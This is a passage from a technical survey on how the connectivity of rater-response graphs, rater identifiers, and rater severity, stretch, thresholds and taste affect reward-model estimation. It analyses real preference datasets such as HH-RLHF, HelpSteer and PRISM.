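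A small λ_conn means that two reward functions can agree on nearly all training pairs and still differ widely on the test responses. With free scores for m responses to one prompt, λ_conn is m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the ordinary Laplacian. With a linear reward model, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the spread of feature differences in training with the spread of features in testing, so λ_conn can be positive even when few responses have been compared directly. A richer class of models cannot raise λ_conn, because it includes more pairs of functions.

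Their error bound says that, with high probability, the average squared error in a test reward gap is at most

constant × [complexity of the model class + √(log(2/δ)/n)] / λ_conn

where n is the number of comparisons and δ is the chance that the bound fails. It assumes that the model class contains the true reward function and that rewards are bounded.

An experiment to test the theory used 16 random vectors as both prompts and responses, with a small neural network supplying the true rewards. It varied a parameter α that controls how likely each response is to be the rejected one. Negative values favour responses with low rewards, positive values favour those with high rewards, and zero makes all 16 equally likely. The chosen responses had to change as well to keep the true reward function the same, so extreme values of α confined most comparisons to a few responses.

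| α | −16 | −4 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_conn | 0.033 | 0.96 | 3.97 | 3.28 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. λ_conn describes the pair of reward functions that is hardest to distinguish, which may not include the true function. Accuracy also depends on the size of the true reward gaps. In another experiment, choosing the rejected responses to maximize λ_conn raised accuracy only when the gaps were large. When the gaps were small, even a modest error could reverse the order of two responses.

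Pukdee and colleagues then trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. They used another reward model to provide the correct answers.

| Training data | Average reward gap | λ_conn (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
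| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity gave the lowest accuracy, although their reward gaps were larger than SHP's. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test data. Four datasets are too few to isolate the effect of connectivity.

None of these values measures how well the raters are connected. Shuffling the rater names in a dataset can completely change which raters are linked, but it does not change λ_conn. A dataset can have a high λ_conn even if one team rates only coding responses and another rates only medical ones, with no way to compare their standards.

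### Reward models with rater terms

Several recent reward models do include a term for each rater. Most of them use choices, from which severity has already cancelled, so they estimate differences in taste or reliability. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* learns features of the prompt and response that all raters share, and gives each rater a separate set of weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) splits the weights of user u into a population part and a personal deviation:

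reward for user u = (text features) × V × (w̄ + δᵤ)

V is a matrix that maps the text features to a smaller set of shared directions. Multiplying V by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every reward unchanged. The data can therefore identify each user's reward function, but not what an individual column of V means. Labelling one column "politeness" would be interpreting an arbitrary choice of axes.

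Users of such a model don't need to have judged the same responses, but each user's comparisons need to vary along all the shared directions. If a user only saw pairs of equally long responses, their taste for brevity can't be inferred from their choices, and the penalty on δᵤ pulls their weight on length towards the population's.

The coding and medical problem arises again with reliability. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a neural reward model for simulated robots on choices from several experts. Each expert has a trust parameter that multiplies the reward gap, like γ in the previous section's judge-aware model, but it can be negative for an expert who systematically prefers the worse behaviour. They prove that the rewards and trust values are identifiable, up to a shift and a common scale that may be negative, under two conditions. The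 comparisons must connect all the robot trajectories, and a chain of shared comparisons with unequal rewards must connect all the experts with nonzero trust.

Their experiments break the second condition, because each expert labels a private set of pairs. Hosseini and colleagues observe that the shared network still lets one expert's labels affect the rewards of trajectories that only others labelled, but they call this "an optimization mechanism, not an identifiability result". If the reward is linear, however, shared parameters can separate reliability from reward when experts judge pairs that differ in the same features. Suppose expert 1 sees only coding pairs and has log-odds of 2 per unit of coding accuracy, while expert 2 sees only medical pairs and has log-odds of 1 per unit of medical accuracy. Expert 2 could be half as reliable, or medical accuracy could matter half as much. If both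 experts instead judge both kinds of pair and expert 2's log-odds are half as large for each, the difference must be due to reliability, even if the experts share no pair.

Hosseini and colleagues' simulations are close to this favourable case. Each of four experts labelled 256 pairs from a separate block of trajectories, and the learner was given the exact form of the reward function, with only 16 parameters unknown. With three reliable experts and one adversarial one, training that started with all rewards at zero found the right direction in all 200 runs. The average trust was about 0.84 for reliable experts and −0.84 for the adversary. With large random starting rewards, training succeeded in only 36% of runs. With three adversaries and one reliable expert, starting from zero always produced the reversed ranking. The labels alone can't determine the direction, so the method depends on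 the assumption that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones.

Czempin and colleagues, whose work Hosseini and colleagues review, avoid the reversal by requiring every annotator's expertise to be non-negative. They select the final model using trusted validation data. For scores, *PEBS* (2026) estimates calibration parameters for each rater and shrinks them. This requires stable rater identifiers, and a developer who discards them can't fit any of these rater terms later, however informative the text is.

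## How connected are real preference datasets?

At the level of single responses, several well-known preference datasets aren't connected at all, because each response has only one rater. Datasets with three or more raters per response are more likely to be connected, but the usual summary statistics can't confirm that they are. Even a badly disconnected dataset may be good enough for comparing the AI models that wrote the responses.

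### What to measure

Eight measurements describe how well a dataset can separate raters from responses.

| Measurement | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Persistent rater identifiers | Whether anyone can estimate rater effects at all |
| Unit judged | What the nodes of the graph are, such as responses, pairs, conversations or AI models |
| Ratings per response (d) | The lowest variance that a response's estimate can have, about σ²/d |
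| Ratings per rater | How much evidence there is about each rater, and whether a few raters dominate |
| Share of responses rated once | How much of the data contributes nothing to the estimates of severity |
| Component sizes | Which comparisons are possible |
| λ2 of the largest component | Whether a bottleneck could make some comparisons imprecise |
| Exact variance ÷ (σ²/d) | How much the unknown severities add to the variance of each estimate |

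Calculating component sizes, λ2 and the variance ratio requires a full list of which rater judged which response, not just the average number of ratings per rater and per response. Suppose two projects each have 300 raters score 10,000 responses, with three raters per response and 100 ratings per rater. If one project uses fixed teams of three and the other picks three raters at random for each response, the first graph has 100 components and the second almost certainly has one.

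Published comparisons of datasets tend to report only summary counts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Community Alignment dataset and compares it with two others on the number of raters, the median number of judgments per rater and the number of raters per prompt, but not on components or λ2. Such counts determine λ2 only under restrictive designs, such as one in which every response has exactly one rater.

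### Seven datasets

The next table covers seven datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF is an early public collection of choices between responses, and its figures come from Zhang and colleagues. *HelpSteer* (2023) preceded HelpSteer2, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that covers coding, science and 13 languages besides English. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back two years later to judge four new models. Most figures in the last column are averages, calculated by dividing the number of labels in the final dataset by the number of raters.

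| Dataset | One judgment is | Raters | Size | Raters per item | Judgments per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | a choice between two responses | 115 | 169,352 choices | 1 | about 1,470 |
| HelpSteer | a set of scores for a response | about 200 | 37,120 responses | 1 | about 190 |
| HelpSteer2 | a set of scores for a response | about 1,000 | 21,362 responses | 3 after filtering | about 64 |
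| HelpSteer3-Preference | a graded choice between two responses | over 6,400 | 40,476 pairs | 3 after filtering | about 19 |
| PRISM | a score for a response | 1,500 | 68,371 responses | 1 | about 46 |
| PRISM-X | a set of judgments on a conversation | 530 | 8,473 conversations | 1 | 16 |
| Community Alignment | a choice among four responses | 3,603 | 233,319 choices | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts | 67 (median) |

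An analyst needs connections between raters to estimate severity in the rows with scores, while in the rows with choices the connections help to estimate reliability instead.

HelpSteer3-Preference has the most raters but little evidence about each one, with an average of 19 comparisons per rater. Under the inattention model described earlier, that is too few to tell whether a given rater is careful or careless, even if the graph connects the raters well.

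Some other datasets have more raters per item. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) needed public data with more than one rater per pair for *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. MultiPref averaged 4.0 human raters per pair across 9,413 pairs, and a set of Reddit summaries averaged 7.56 across 3,217 pairs. DICES, a safety dataset, also has several raters per conversation.

### Individual labels without identifiers

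Correcting for rater bias requires rater identifiers, which only some datasets release. PRISM attaches a pseudonymous identifier to every rating, and PRISM-X links its data to the same participants. Community Alignment keeps each rater's choices separate. It also includes a subset of raters who completed at least ten conversations, which implies that users can follow a rater across conversations. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF do not separate choices by rater.

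A dataset can include individual labels without identifying who gave them. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, note that HelpSteer2 originally contained only mean scores and that a later update added the individual annotations. These are useful for measuring disagreement, but correcting for rater bias requires an identifier that stays with each person throughout the dataset. Suppose the same two people rate two responses, and each response receives a 2 and a 4. Without identifiers, we can't tell whether one person gave both 2s or each person gave one. In the first case, the person who gave both 2s is probably stricter. In the second, the two people are equally strict on average but disagree about which response is better.

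*dedup filtered HS3*, a filtered copy of HelpSteer3 on Hugging Face, stores up to three individual preferences for each pair in a list and has no separate column for the rater. The original may contain more information.

For choices, Halpern and colleagues explain that, without rater identities, the only observable data are the fractions of raters who prefer each response. Infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same fractions, so no method can recover the true mixture. Their method instead trains a small set of reward models so that the share of models preferring each response matches the observed fraction of raters. This is a sensible goal when only the fractions are available, but the method can't correct for a careless rater, whose choices are already counted in those fractions.

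Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. With the lost rater identifiers, an analyst could check how much of the remaining disagreement comes from stable differences between raters.

### One rating per response

The simplest graph is a collection of stars, each with one rater at the centre and that rater's responses around it. Wang and colleagues report that HelpSteer used one rater for each response, so its graph has this shape. With about 200 raters, the graph has about 200 components, which leaves about 199 differences in rater severity unknown.

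PRISM's graph is also disconnected, but for a different reason. Its participants wrote their own prompts and scored only the replies to them. No reply was scored by more than one participant unless two of them happened to type the same prompt and receive the same reply. The graph therefore has about 1,500 components, one for each participant, and λ2 is zero.

The usual remedy of keeping the largest component fails badly here because it would keep only one rater. The component is a star, which has a λ2 of 1 at any size, so an analyst who computed λ2 only for this component might conclude that the dataset was very well connected after discarding nearly all the data. Counting the raters in the component would reveal the mistake.

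A developer can still turn one participant's scores into preference pairs, but can't tell whether a reply that one participant scored 70 is better than a reply that another scored 60.

Community Alignment partly avoids this problem. Its raters began with prompts that other raters also saw, then moved on to prompts of their own. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which accounts for at least 25,820 choices, or 11% of the total. But each conversation had two to four turns, and the rater wrote every prompt after the first, so at least half of the choices concern responses that only one person judged. Those choices can still train a reward model, but data on rater reliability must come from the shared first turns.

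### Partial overlap and filtering

HelpSteer2 has three ratings per response after filtering, so its graph could be connected. The figures support the earlier point that its raters seldom scored the same samples. Each of the 10,681 prompts has three raters, who form three pairs, so at most 32,043 pairs of raters share a prompt. That is about 6% of the 499,500 pairs that a thousand raters can form.

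This isn't necessarily a problem. An average rater has about 32 prompts and shares them with up to 64 other people, while a random graph of 1,000 nodes needs only about seven links per node to be connected. Random assignment would therefore have been more than enough to connect the raters. The real assignment may have been less even, since the prompts went to the vendor in several deliveries. If different raters worked on different deliveries, comparisons across deliveries could depend on the few people who worked on more than one. A list of who rated which prompts would show whether that happened.

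Filtering creates another difficulty because it makes the links that remain in the graph depend on the scores. When the first three raters of a HelpSteer2 response differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, two more people rated it, and the final dataset kept only the three ratings that agreed best. In total, the filters removed about half of all annotations. This reduces noise, but the variance formulas given earlier assume that the links don't depend on the scores.

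An analyst who studies only the filtered data will tend to underestimate how much raters differ in severity. As an extreme example, suppose a rater scores one response in four too low by 3 points and agrees with everyone else on the rest. The rater's average effect is −0.75, but if the filter removes every score that is 3 points too low, the rater's estimated effect is zero. HelpSteer3-Preference also kept the three annotations that agreed best, so the same caution applies to estimates of its raters' reliability.

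Community Alignment used a safer check. During training, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, and raters who failed two or more were removed. Because the right answer was obvious, the tests screened out inattentive raters without penalizing unusual taste. Auditors also reviewed the raters' written explanations, which required more judgment.

### Small panels and busy raters

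At the other extreme, a few raters score every response. PersonalLLM, which Halpern and colleagues also used, has ten model-based scores for each response. Its 9,402 training prompts yield 263,256 pairs, or 28 per prompt, which is the number of pairs that eight responses form. If the same ten models scored all 75,216 responses, the graph is complete and λ2 is 1. The estimated difference between any two responses then has a variance of 0.2σ², because the same ten raters scored both. Ten people could hardly score 75,000 responses each, so human panels of this kind are usually limited to small evaluations, such as the summary ratings from 15 people that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed.

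Having few raters doesn't guarantee that the graph is connected, let alone complete. HH-RLHF had 115 raters, but Zhang and colleagues note that 28 of them supplied most of the labels. Those 28 must have averaged over 3,000 choices each, or nearly 2% of the dataset per rater. If one of them strongly preferred long answers, the reward model could learn that preference from thousands of examples. The work was much more evenly spread in Community Alignment, where the busiest rater completed 249 conversations and the median rater 26.

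HH-RLHF had one rater per prompt and does not identify who made each choice, so no shared prompts link its raters and their choices cannot be separated. Otherwise, having a few busy raters could have been an advantage, because three thousand choices are enough to measure a person's reliability well and 28 raters need only 27 well-placed links to form one component.

### Pools split by language or expertise

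Many projects divide raters by skill, which makes sense for quality but removes links between groups of raters. HelpSteer3-Preference required relevant degrees for its science subset, software engineering experience for its coding subset and fluency for its multilingual subset. Scale AI managed the raters for the general, science and coding subsets, and another company, Translated, managed those for the multilingual subset.

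The two companies' raters used the scale differently. Most judgments in the three Scale AI subsets clustered around "better" in one direction or the other, while those in the multilingual subset clustered around a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. Alternatively, they suggest, the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, and so produced smaller differences in quality.

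Neither the company nor the source of the prompts fully explains the pattern. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet the coding judgments have two peaks. HelpSteer2-Preference, whose prompts came mostly from ShareGPT, has a single peak, although Scale AI supplied the raters for HelpSteer2. Prompt difficulty, rater instructions and the company could all have contributed. If raters from both companies had judged some of the same pairs, the developers could have measured how much the companies' judgments differed.

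If a developer weights the loss by the strength of each preference, the coding pairs will influence training more than the multilingual pairs. That is appropriate if the coding responses differed more in quality, but not if Scale AI's raters just used stronger words.

In Community Alignment, the pools are divided by language. Raters in France, Italy and Brazil worked in their own languages, those in the United States in English, and those in India in either Hindi or English. Professional translators translated the 1,146 English prompts, but a language model generated responses to the prompts in each language. The response graph therefore has at least five components, unless some raters worked in more than one language. English prompts could link raters in the United States to those in India who worked in English, but raters who worked in Hindi would share no responses with either group.

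An analyst could join these pools by treating a prompt and its translations as one item, but the responses differ, so this would not separate differences between raters from differences between responses. Zhang and colleagues' separate survey has a better design. They recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries and showed each person 20 prompts chosen at random from 60, each with four responses. Translators translated both the prompts and the responses. Two people who answered in the same language had about seven prompts in common on average. An analyst can also compare people who answered in different languages, if translation is assumed not to change the quality of the responses.

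### Models as the unit

A dataset that is disconnected when each node is a response can be well connected when each node is a model. PRISM's raters had no responses in common, but the responses came from only 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues found that the average participant in the balanced part of the dataset rated 14 of the models. Any two participants who each rated 14 of the 21 must have at least seven in common, so these participants are all in one component when the nodes are models.

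The simplest analysis of this graph is

score = model effect + rater effect + noise

The analysis can rank the models, but its rater effect doesn't measure severity alone. Suppose two participants are equally strict. One asks easy questions, and the models' replies deserve an average of 80. The other asks hard questions, and the replies deserve an average of 60. The analysis gives the second participant an effect 20 points lower because it can't separate the difficulty of the questions from the severity of the rater. Correcting the scores with that estimate would raise the second participant's scores by 20 points relative to the first's and hide a real difference in the quality of the replies.

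Comparisons between models are safer when the analysis gives each conversation its own effect. In the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, one person scored up to four models' replies to the same prompt. Subtracting one of these scores from another cancels the person's severity and the prompt's difficulty. Each opening turn is like one of Yates's incomplete blocks, with models in place of crop varieties. Models that never appeared in the same conversation can be compared through other models.

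Kirk and colleagues suggest that future work consider effects for participants, models and conversations together. Because each conversation belongs to one participant, the three sets of effects can't be separately identified without a further constraint. This doesn't affect the comparison between models, but the participant effects still can't be read as severities.

Ratings from later turns need more care because participants continued with the model they had rated highest, so a model that got a lucky score in the opening turn also received more ratings afterwards. Both replies in a later turn came from the same model, so the difference between their ratings doesn't show how that model compares with others. Kirk and colleagues based their ranking on opening prompts only, which avoids both problems.

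A single effect per model also hides differences between topics. Zephyr-7b ranked highly in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern, so each model's overall rank depends on the mix of conversations. Estimating effects per model instead of per response helps with choosing between models, but it can't correct the response scores or provide the label for each reply that a reward model needs.

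PRISM-X has an even denser graph. The plan was for each of 530 participants to judge all four models in each of four conversation topics, which makes 8,480 conversations, and the dataset contains 8,473. Each link between a participant and a model represents four conversations, so the seven missing ones can remove at most one link. Since nearly every participant judged every model, plain averages already give a fair comparison of all four.

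Even here, it matters what counts as one model. The model that used personalized prompts had four versions, and each participant saw only one, chosen at random. An analyst can still compare the versions, because everyone also judged the same two non-personalized models. Another model was fine-tuned with separate learned parameters for each participant, so no two people judged exactly the same model. Its average score describes how well personalization worked across the group, but it can't show whether one participant's version was better than another's, because each version had only one rater.

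### Merging datasets

Two datasets with no raters or responses in common remain disconnected even when they are combined in one file. Combining five such datasets, each connected internally, leaves four unknown offsets between them, however large the datasets are.

The average helpfulness score rose from 2.79 in HelpSteer to 2.87 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger models, which is plausible. But HelpSteer2 had about five times as many raters and a different annotation procedure. If its raters were 0.2 points stricter, the true improvement was 0.28 points, and if they were 0.2 points more lenient, the responses were slightly worse. It's impossible to tell these cases apart from the averages alone.

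Rescaling each dataset to the same mean and spread doesn't solve the problem because, like any re-centring, it assumes that the responses in each dataset were equally good on average. When the scales differ, as with HelpSteer2's 0 to 4 and PRISM's 1 to 100, the analyst also has to assume how many points on one equal a point on the other.

Merging choices is less risky, because each pair stays within its own dataset and severity cancels out. It is also common. Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe two datasets, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, that combine earlier collections, some labeled by humans and others by language models. The sources may still differ in how reliably their raters choose, which a plain Bradley–Terry model does not account for.

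Shared raters can connect datasets that have no responses in common. PRISM and PRISM-X share 530 people, so an analyst could use their scores to compare the language models of 2023 with newer ones. The slider had the same labels in both studies, but people scored single replies of about 50 words or fewer in PRISM and whole conversations in PRISM-X. By then they had also had two more years to get used to AI. If everyone had become 10 points stricter, the newer models would look 10 points worse than they were.

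Allowing each person a different severity in each study would remove that assumption, but each person would then become two separate raters, and the graph would split in two again. Measuring the change in severity would have required the participants to score some of the old replies a second time.

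## Which biases survive in a well-connected graph?

Links between raters show how the raters differ, but they can't reveal a bias that every rater shares. Comparisons based on these links can also be misleading when a rater's severity varies or when the scores affect who rates what.

### Bias that every rater shares

Suppose every rater adds 2 points to a long response. In this version of the worked example, Q is long, and S and L each score all three responses.

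| Response | Quality | Length bonus | Score from S | Score from L | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The graph is complete, λ2 is 1, and the two-way model fits all six scores exactly. But the model puts Q a point ahead of P, when P is actually a point better. A quality of 3 with a length bonus of 2 produces the same scores as a quality of 5 with no bonus, so more ratings from people with the same habit won't show which explanation is right. Side-by-side choices don't solve the problem either, because the bonus is attached to the response and doesn't cancel as a rater's severity does.

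Adding raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it closer to the truth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often language models acting as judges make the same mistakes. Across ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 4.8 independent ones (1/0.21). *JABER* (2026) lists response length, presentation order and a preference for a model's own output among the possible causes of such errors. Its quality-control method therefore allows that judges may agree because the label is right or because they share a bias.

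Only a standard from outside the panel can separate the length bonus from quality. If a developer has trusted quality values for a few responses, subtracting them from the estimated response effects leaves a constant plus the length bonus. These responses must vary in length, because otherwise the bonus can't be distinguished from the constant. A developer could also pad some responses with empty sentences and see whether their estimated effects rise. This test assumes that padding adds no quality, which is also a judgment from outside the panel.

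Held-out labels from the same raters are not an independent standard. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, notes that a model that repeats the humans' errors will agree with them. Agreement can also understate a better model's quality. In simulations where only the humans were biased, a better model agreed with them less, and its pass rate fell to about 0.90 on all three tests the paper compared.

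### Raters who stretch the scale

Some raters use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. A simple model gives rater j a stretch aⱼ > 0 as well as a rater effect bⱼ:

score = aⱼ × quality + bⱼ

If the same raters each scored two responses once, the difference between the raw averages is the true gap multiplied by the raters' average stretch. The better response still comes out ahead, apart from noise, but the size of the gap is unreliable. If different raters scored the two responses, correcting for severity alone can put them in the wrong order.

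One shared response is enough to compare two raters' severities when they have the same stretch, but not when their stretches differ. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) gives a sufficient condition for comparing raters whose stretches differ, called double connectivity. The procedure starts with each rater as a separate group and merges any two groups that have scored at least two of the same responses, until no more can merge. Two shared responses are enough because two straight lines that share two points must be the same line.

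In this example, four raters score six responses without noise:

| Rater | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 | Response 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 8 | – | – | – |
| B | – | 5 | 7 | 6 | – | – |
| C | 1 | – | – | 9 | 7 | – |
| D | – | – | – | – | 3 | 5 |

A and B share responses 2 and 3, so they merge. A scores these responses 4 points apart and B scores them 2 points apart, so one of B's points equals two of A's. B's score of 6 for response 4 is halfway between B's scores for responses 2 and 3, which makes it a 6 on A's scale.

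C shares only one response with A and one with B, but two with the merged group. Those two, responses 1 and 4, are at 2 and 6 on A's scale, and C gave them 1 and 9. One point on C's scale is therefore worth half a point on A's, and C's score of 7 for response 5 converts to 5 on A's scale.

D shares only response 5 with the others, so the procedure stops. If D's points are worth the same as A's, response 6 has a quality of 7, below response 3. If they are worth twice as much, its quality is 9, above response 3. The ordinary graph is connected, so the two-way model would still give response 6 a single value. If D also rated any one of the first four responses, the merger would be complete.

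With stretch parameters, the minimum number of ratings needed to estimate everything rises by one for each rater after the first. Joining two pools of raters also requires at least two bridge responses instead of one.

Tan and colleagues prove that double connectivity guarantees the correct relative gaps between all the responses if one merged group covers them all. The theorem assumes no noise, scores that are linear in quality, and no two responses of equal quality. They prove the converse only for the worst case: without double connectivity, some set of scores consistent with the same links between raters will fail to give the correct gaps.

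A particular dataset may therefore be identified even though the procedure merges no raters. Suppose four raters score six responses, and each pair of raters shares exactly one response. Rater 1 shares responses of quality 1, 2 and 3 with raters 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Raters 2 and 3 share one of quality 4, raters 2 and 4 share one of quality 5, and raters 3 and 4 share one of quality 6. The same scores would also fit qualities of 1, 2, 3, 7, 9 and 12. But if the last response instead has quality 7, only one set of relative gaps fits.

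Noise makes two shared responses much less useful. If two raters have equal stretch and their shared responses differ in quality by g points, the estimated ratio of their stretches has a standard deviation of roughly 2σ/g. When σ = 1 and g = 4, that is 0.5, so one rater could easily appear to use a scale twice as wide as the other's. When g = 1, the estimate is useless. Shared responses should therefore vary widely in quality.

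Tan and colleagues tested double connectivity in a simulation with 350 reviewers, 1,000 papers and five papers per reviewer. With doubly connected assignments, their method found the best tenth of the papers perfectly when there was no noise, and it still gave better results than with random assignments when there was. When raters make choices instead of giving scores, the reliability parameter γ is the counterpart of stretch.

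### Where raters place the boundaries between grades

Most raters choose from a small number of grades, and they may disagree about where one grade ends and the next begins. Suppose raters A and B both switch from grade 1 to grade 2 at a quality of 3, but A starts giving grade 3 at a quality of 6 and B at 8.

| Quality | Grade from A | Grade from B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
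| 9 | 3 | 3 |

Rater B is stricter than rater A only for responses with a quality between 6 and 8. If all the responses they both scored have a quality below 6, the two-way model will estimate no difference between the raters, however many responses they share. Its quality estimate for a response of quality 7 will then be one grade higher if A scores it than if B does.

The many-facet Rasch model handles grades better than least squares does, but the usual version doesn't solve this problem. It describes the choice between one grade and the grade below as

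log-odds of grade k over grade k − 1 = quality − severity − τₖ

where τₖ is the threshold for grade k. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this model separately to human raters and language models, with an extra term for the aspect of quality that they are scoring. The two groups can therefore have different thresholds, but every rater within a group has the same ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish discuss centrality, a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, as a rater effect alongside severity. Describing it requires thresholds that vary by rater.

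Such a model needs a lot of data to estimate. With five grades, each rater has four thresholds, and only responses whose quality is near a threshold give much information about it. If a rater never gives the top grade, the scores show that the last threshold is high but put no upper limit on it.

Raters can agree well without using the grades properly. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models rated social media comments for signs of hate speech. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the estimated thresholds were out of order, which means that at least one middle grade was never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Yet the models agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement). People also had trouble with the scale, and the researchers who built the comment collection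 had already reduced these three questions to two grades.

Raters may also place the boundaries between grades differently, so that one rater's "slightly better" is another's "much better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models that learn how large a reward gap each grade represents, instead of using values set by the developer. On held-out data, their models predicted the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. But the models use the same boundaries for all raters, so the method can't correct for vendors whose raters use the grades differently, as may have happened in HelpSteer3-Preference.

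### Tastes that differ between raters

Raters may also value a feature such as length or caution differently. Let z be a response's length and tⱼ be rater j's taste for it:

score = quality + rater effect + tⱼ × z + noise

Suppose A gives a short response a 3 and a long one a 5, while B gives them a 3 and a 4. If z is 0 for the short response and 1 for the long one, A values length by 1 point more than B does. The scores don't show how much either of them values it in absolute terms:

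| Quality advantage of the long response | A's taste for length | B's taste for length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |

Every row fits the four scores exactly. More generally, adding a constant c to every rater's taste and subtracting c × z from every response's quality leaves all the scores unchanged. We can use the scores to identify how each rater deviates from the average taste, but not to separate the average taste from quality.

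This free constant is much more troublesome than the one for severity, because changing the convention for the average taste can reverse the order of two responses. The usual convention sets the average taste to zero, which defines quality as what the average panel member likes. In the example, this puts the long response 1.5 points ahead. If a third rater joins and scores the long response 2 points below the short one, the lead falls to a third of a point, although neither response has changed.

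The choice of panel is therefore part of the definition of quality. *Whose Gold?* (2026) treats this choice as one to make before deciding how to combine individual judgments. It finds that different pools of annotators often disagree about individual items, and that small leaderboards hide this disagreement.

Even estimating the deviations requires suitable data. Two raters' tastes for length can be compared directly only if the responses they both rated vary in length. If they share 20 responses, half short and half long, the estimated difference between their tastes has a standard deviation of 0.63σ. If σ is 1 point, this comparison could easily miss a half-point difference.

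Many of these differences can reasonably be called legitimate preferences instead of bias. A person who wants brief answers isn't making a mistake, and on some questions the user is the best authority. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, written with and without access to personal information about them. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other one 41.9% of the time. Automatic evaluators chose personalized answers far more often. Treating the participants' reluctance as a bias and correcting their labels to match the evaluators more closely would have removed the information the study was designed to collect.

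The argument is weaker when there is a fact to check. A rater who likes long answers because they look thorough may prefer one with a wrong dosage, and might reverse the choice after looking the dosage up. The two-way model doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of taste, so the developer has to decide which to remove. Adjusting for individual deviations makes sense for a general reward model, so that a response's score doesn't depend on who rated it. A personalized model should keep the deviations that reflect real preferences.

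### When a model also estimates disagreement

Without rater identifiers, a developer can't estimate individual tastes but can still try to model how much opinions vary. A Gaussian reward model gives each response an average reward r and a spread s, and predicts

P(first preferred to second) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone can't identify these values. Adding a constant to every r changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 with spreads of 1 give the first response a 76% chance of winning. So do rewards of 4 and 2 with spreads of 2. An unlimited number of comparisons between all the responses would not show which version is right.

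The ordinary Bradley–Terry model avoids the scaling problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance. Fang and colleagues keep the spread flexible and add two anchor labels for each response, which record whether its reward exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of exceeding these thresholds. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

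If the thresholds are 2 and 4, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0. The response's average reward is therefore 4, and its spread is about 2.

Two anchors therefore solve the identification problem, provided the thresholds mean the same thing for every response. Fang and colleagues took their anchor labels from existing reward models or language-model judges and reported better performance than other methods on four preference datasets. But if a judge overrates long answers, its anchor labels for those answers will be too high. The anchors set the zero point and scale of the rewards relative to the judge's standard, and we can't tell from them whether that standard is biased. If people with different standards supplied the anchor labels, the problem of rater-specific boundaries would return.

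### Which assignments are safe?

Uneven assignment is harmless in the two-way model if it depends only on the constant quality and rater effects, and not on eᵢⱼ, the noise in rater j's score of response i. This noise includes any special match between the two. Least squares treats the quality effects, the rater effects and the graph as given, which *Network Robust Inference for Fixed-Effect Regressions* (Sakamoto, 2025) describes as the standard approach for such models. A developer can therefore send all the difficult or low-quality responses to severe raters without biasing the estimates, if the graph is connected.

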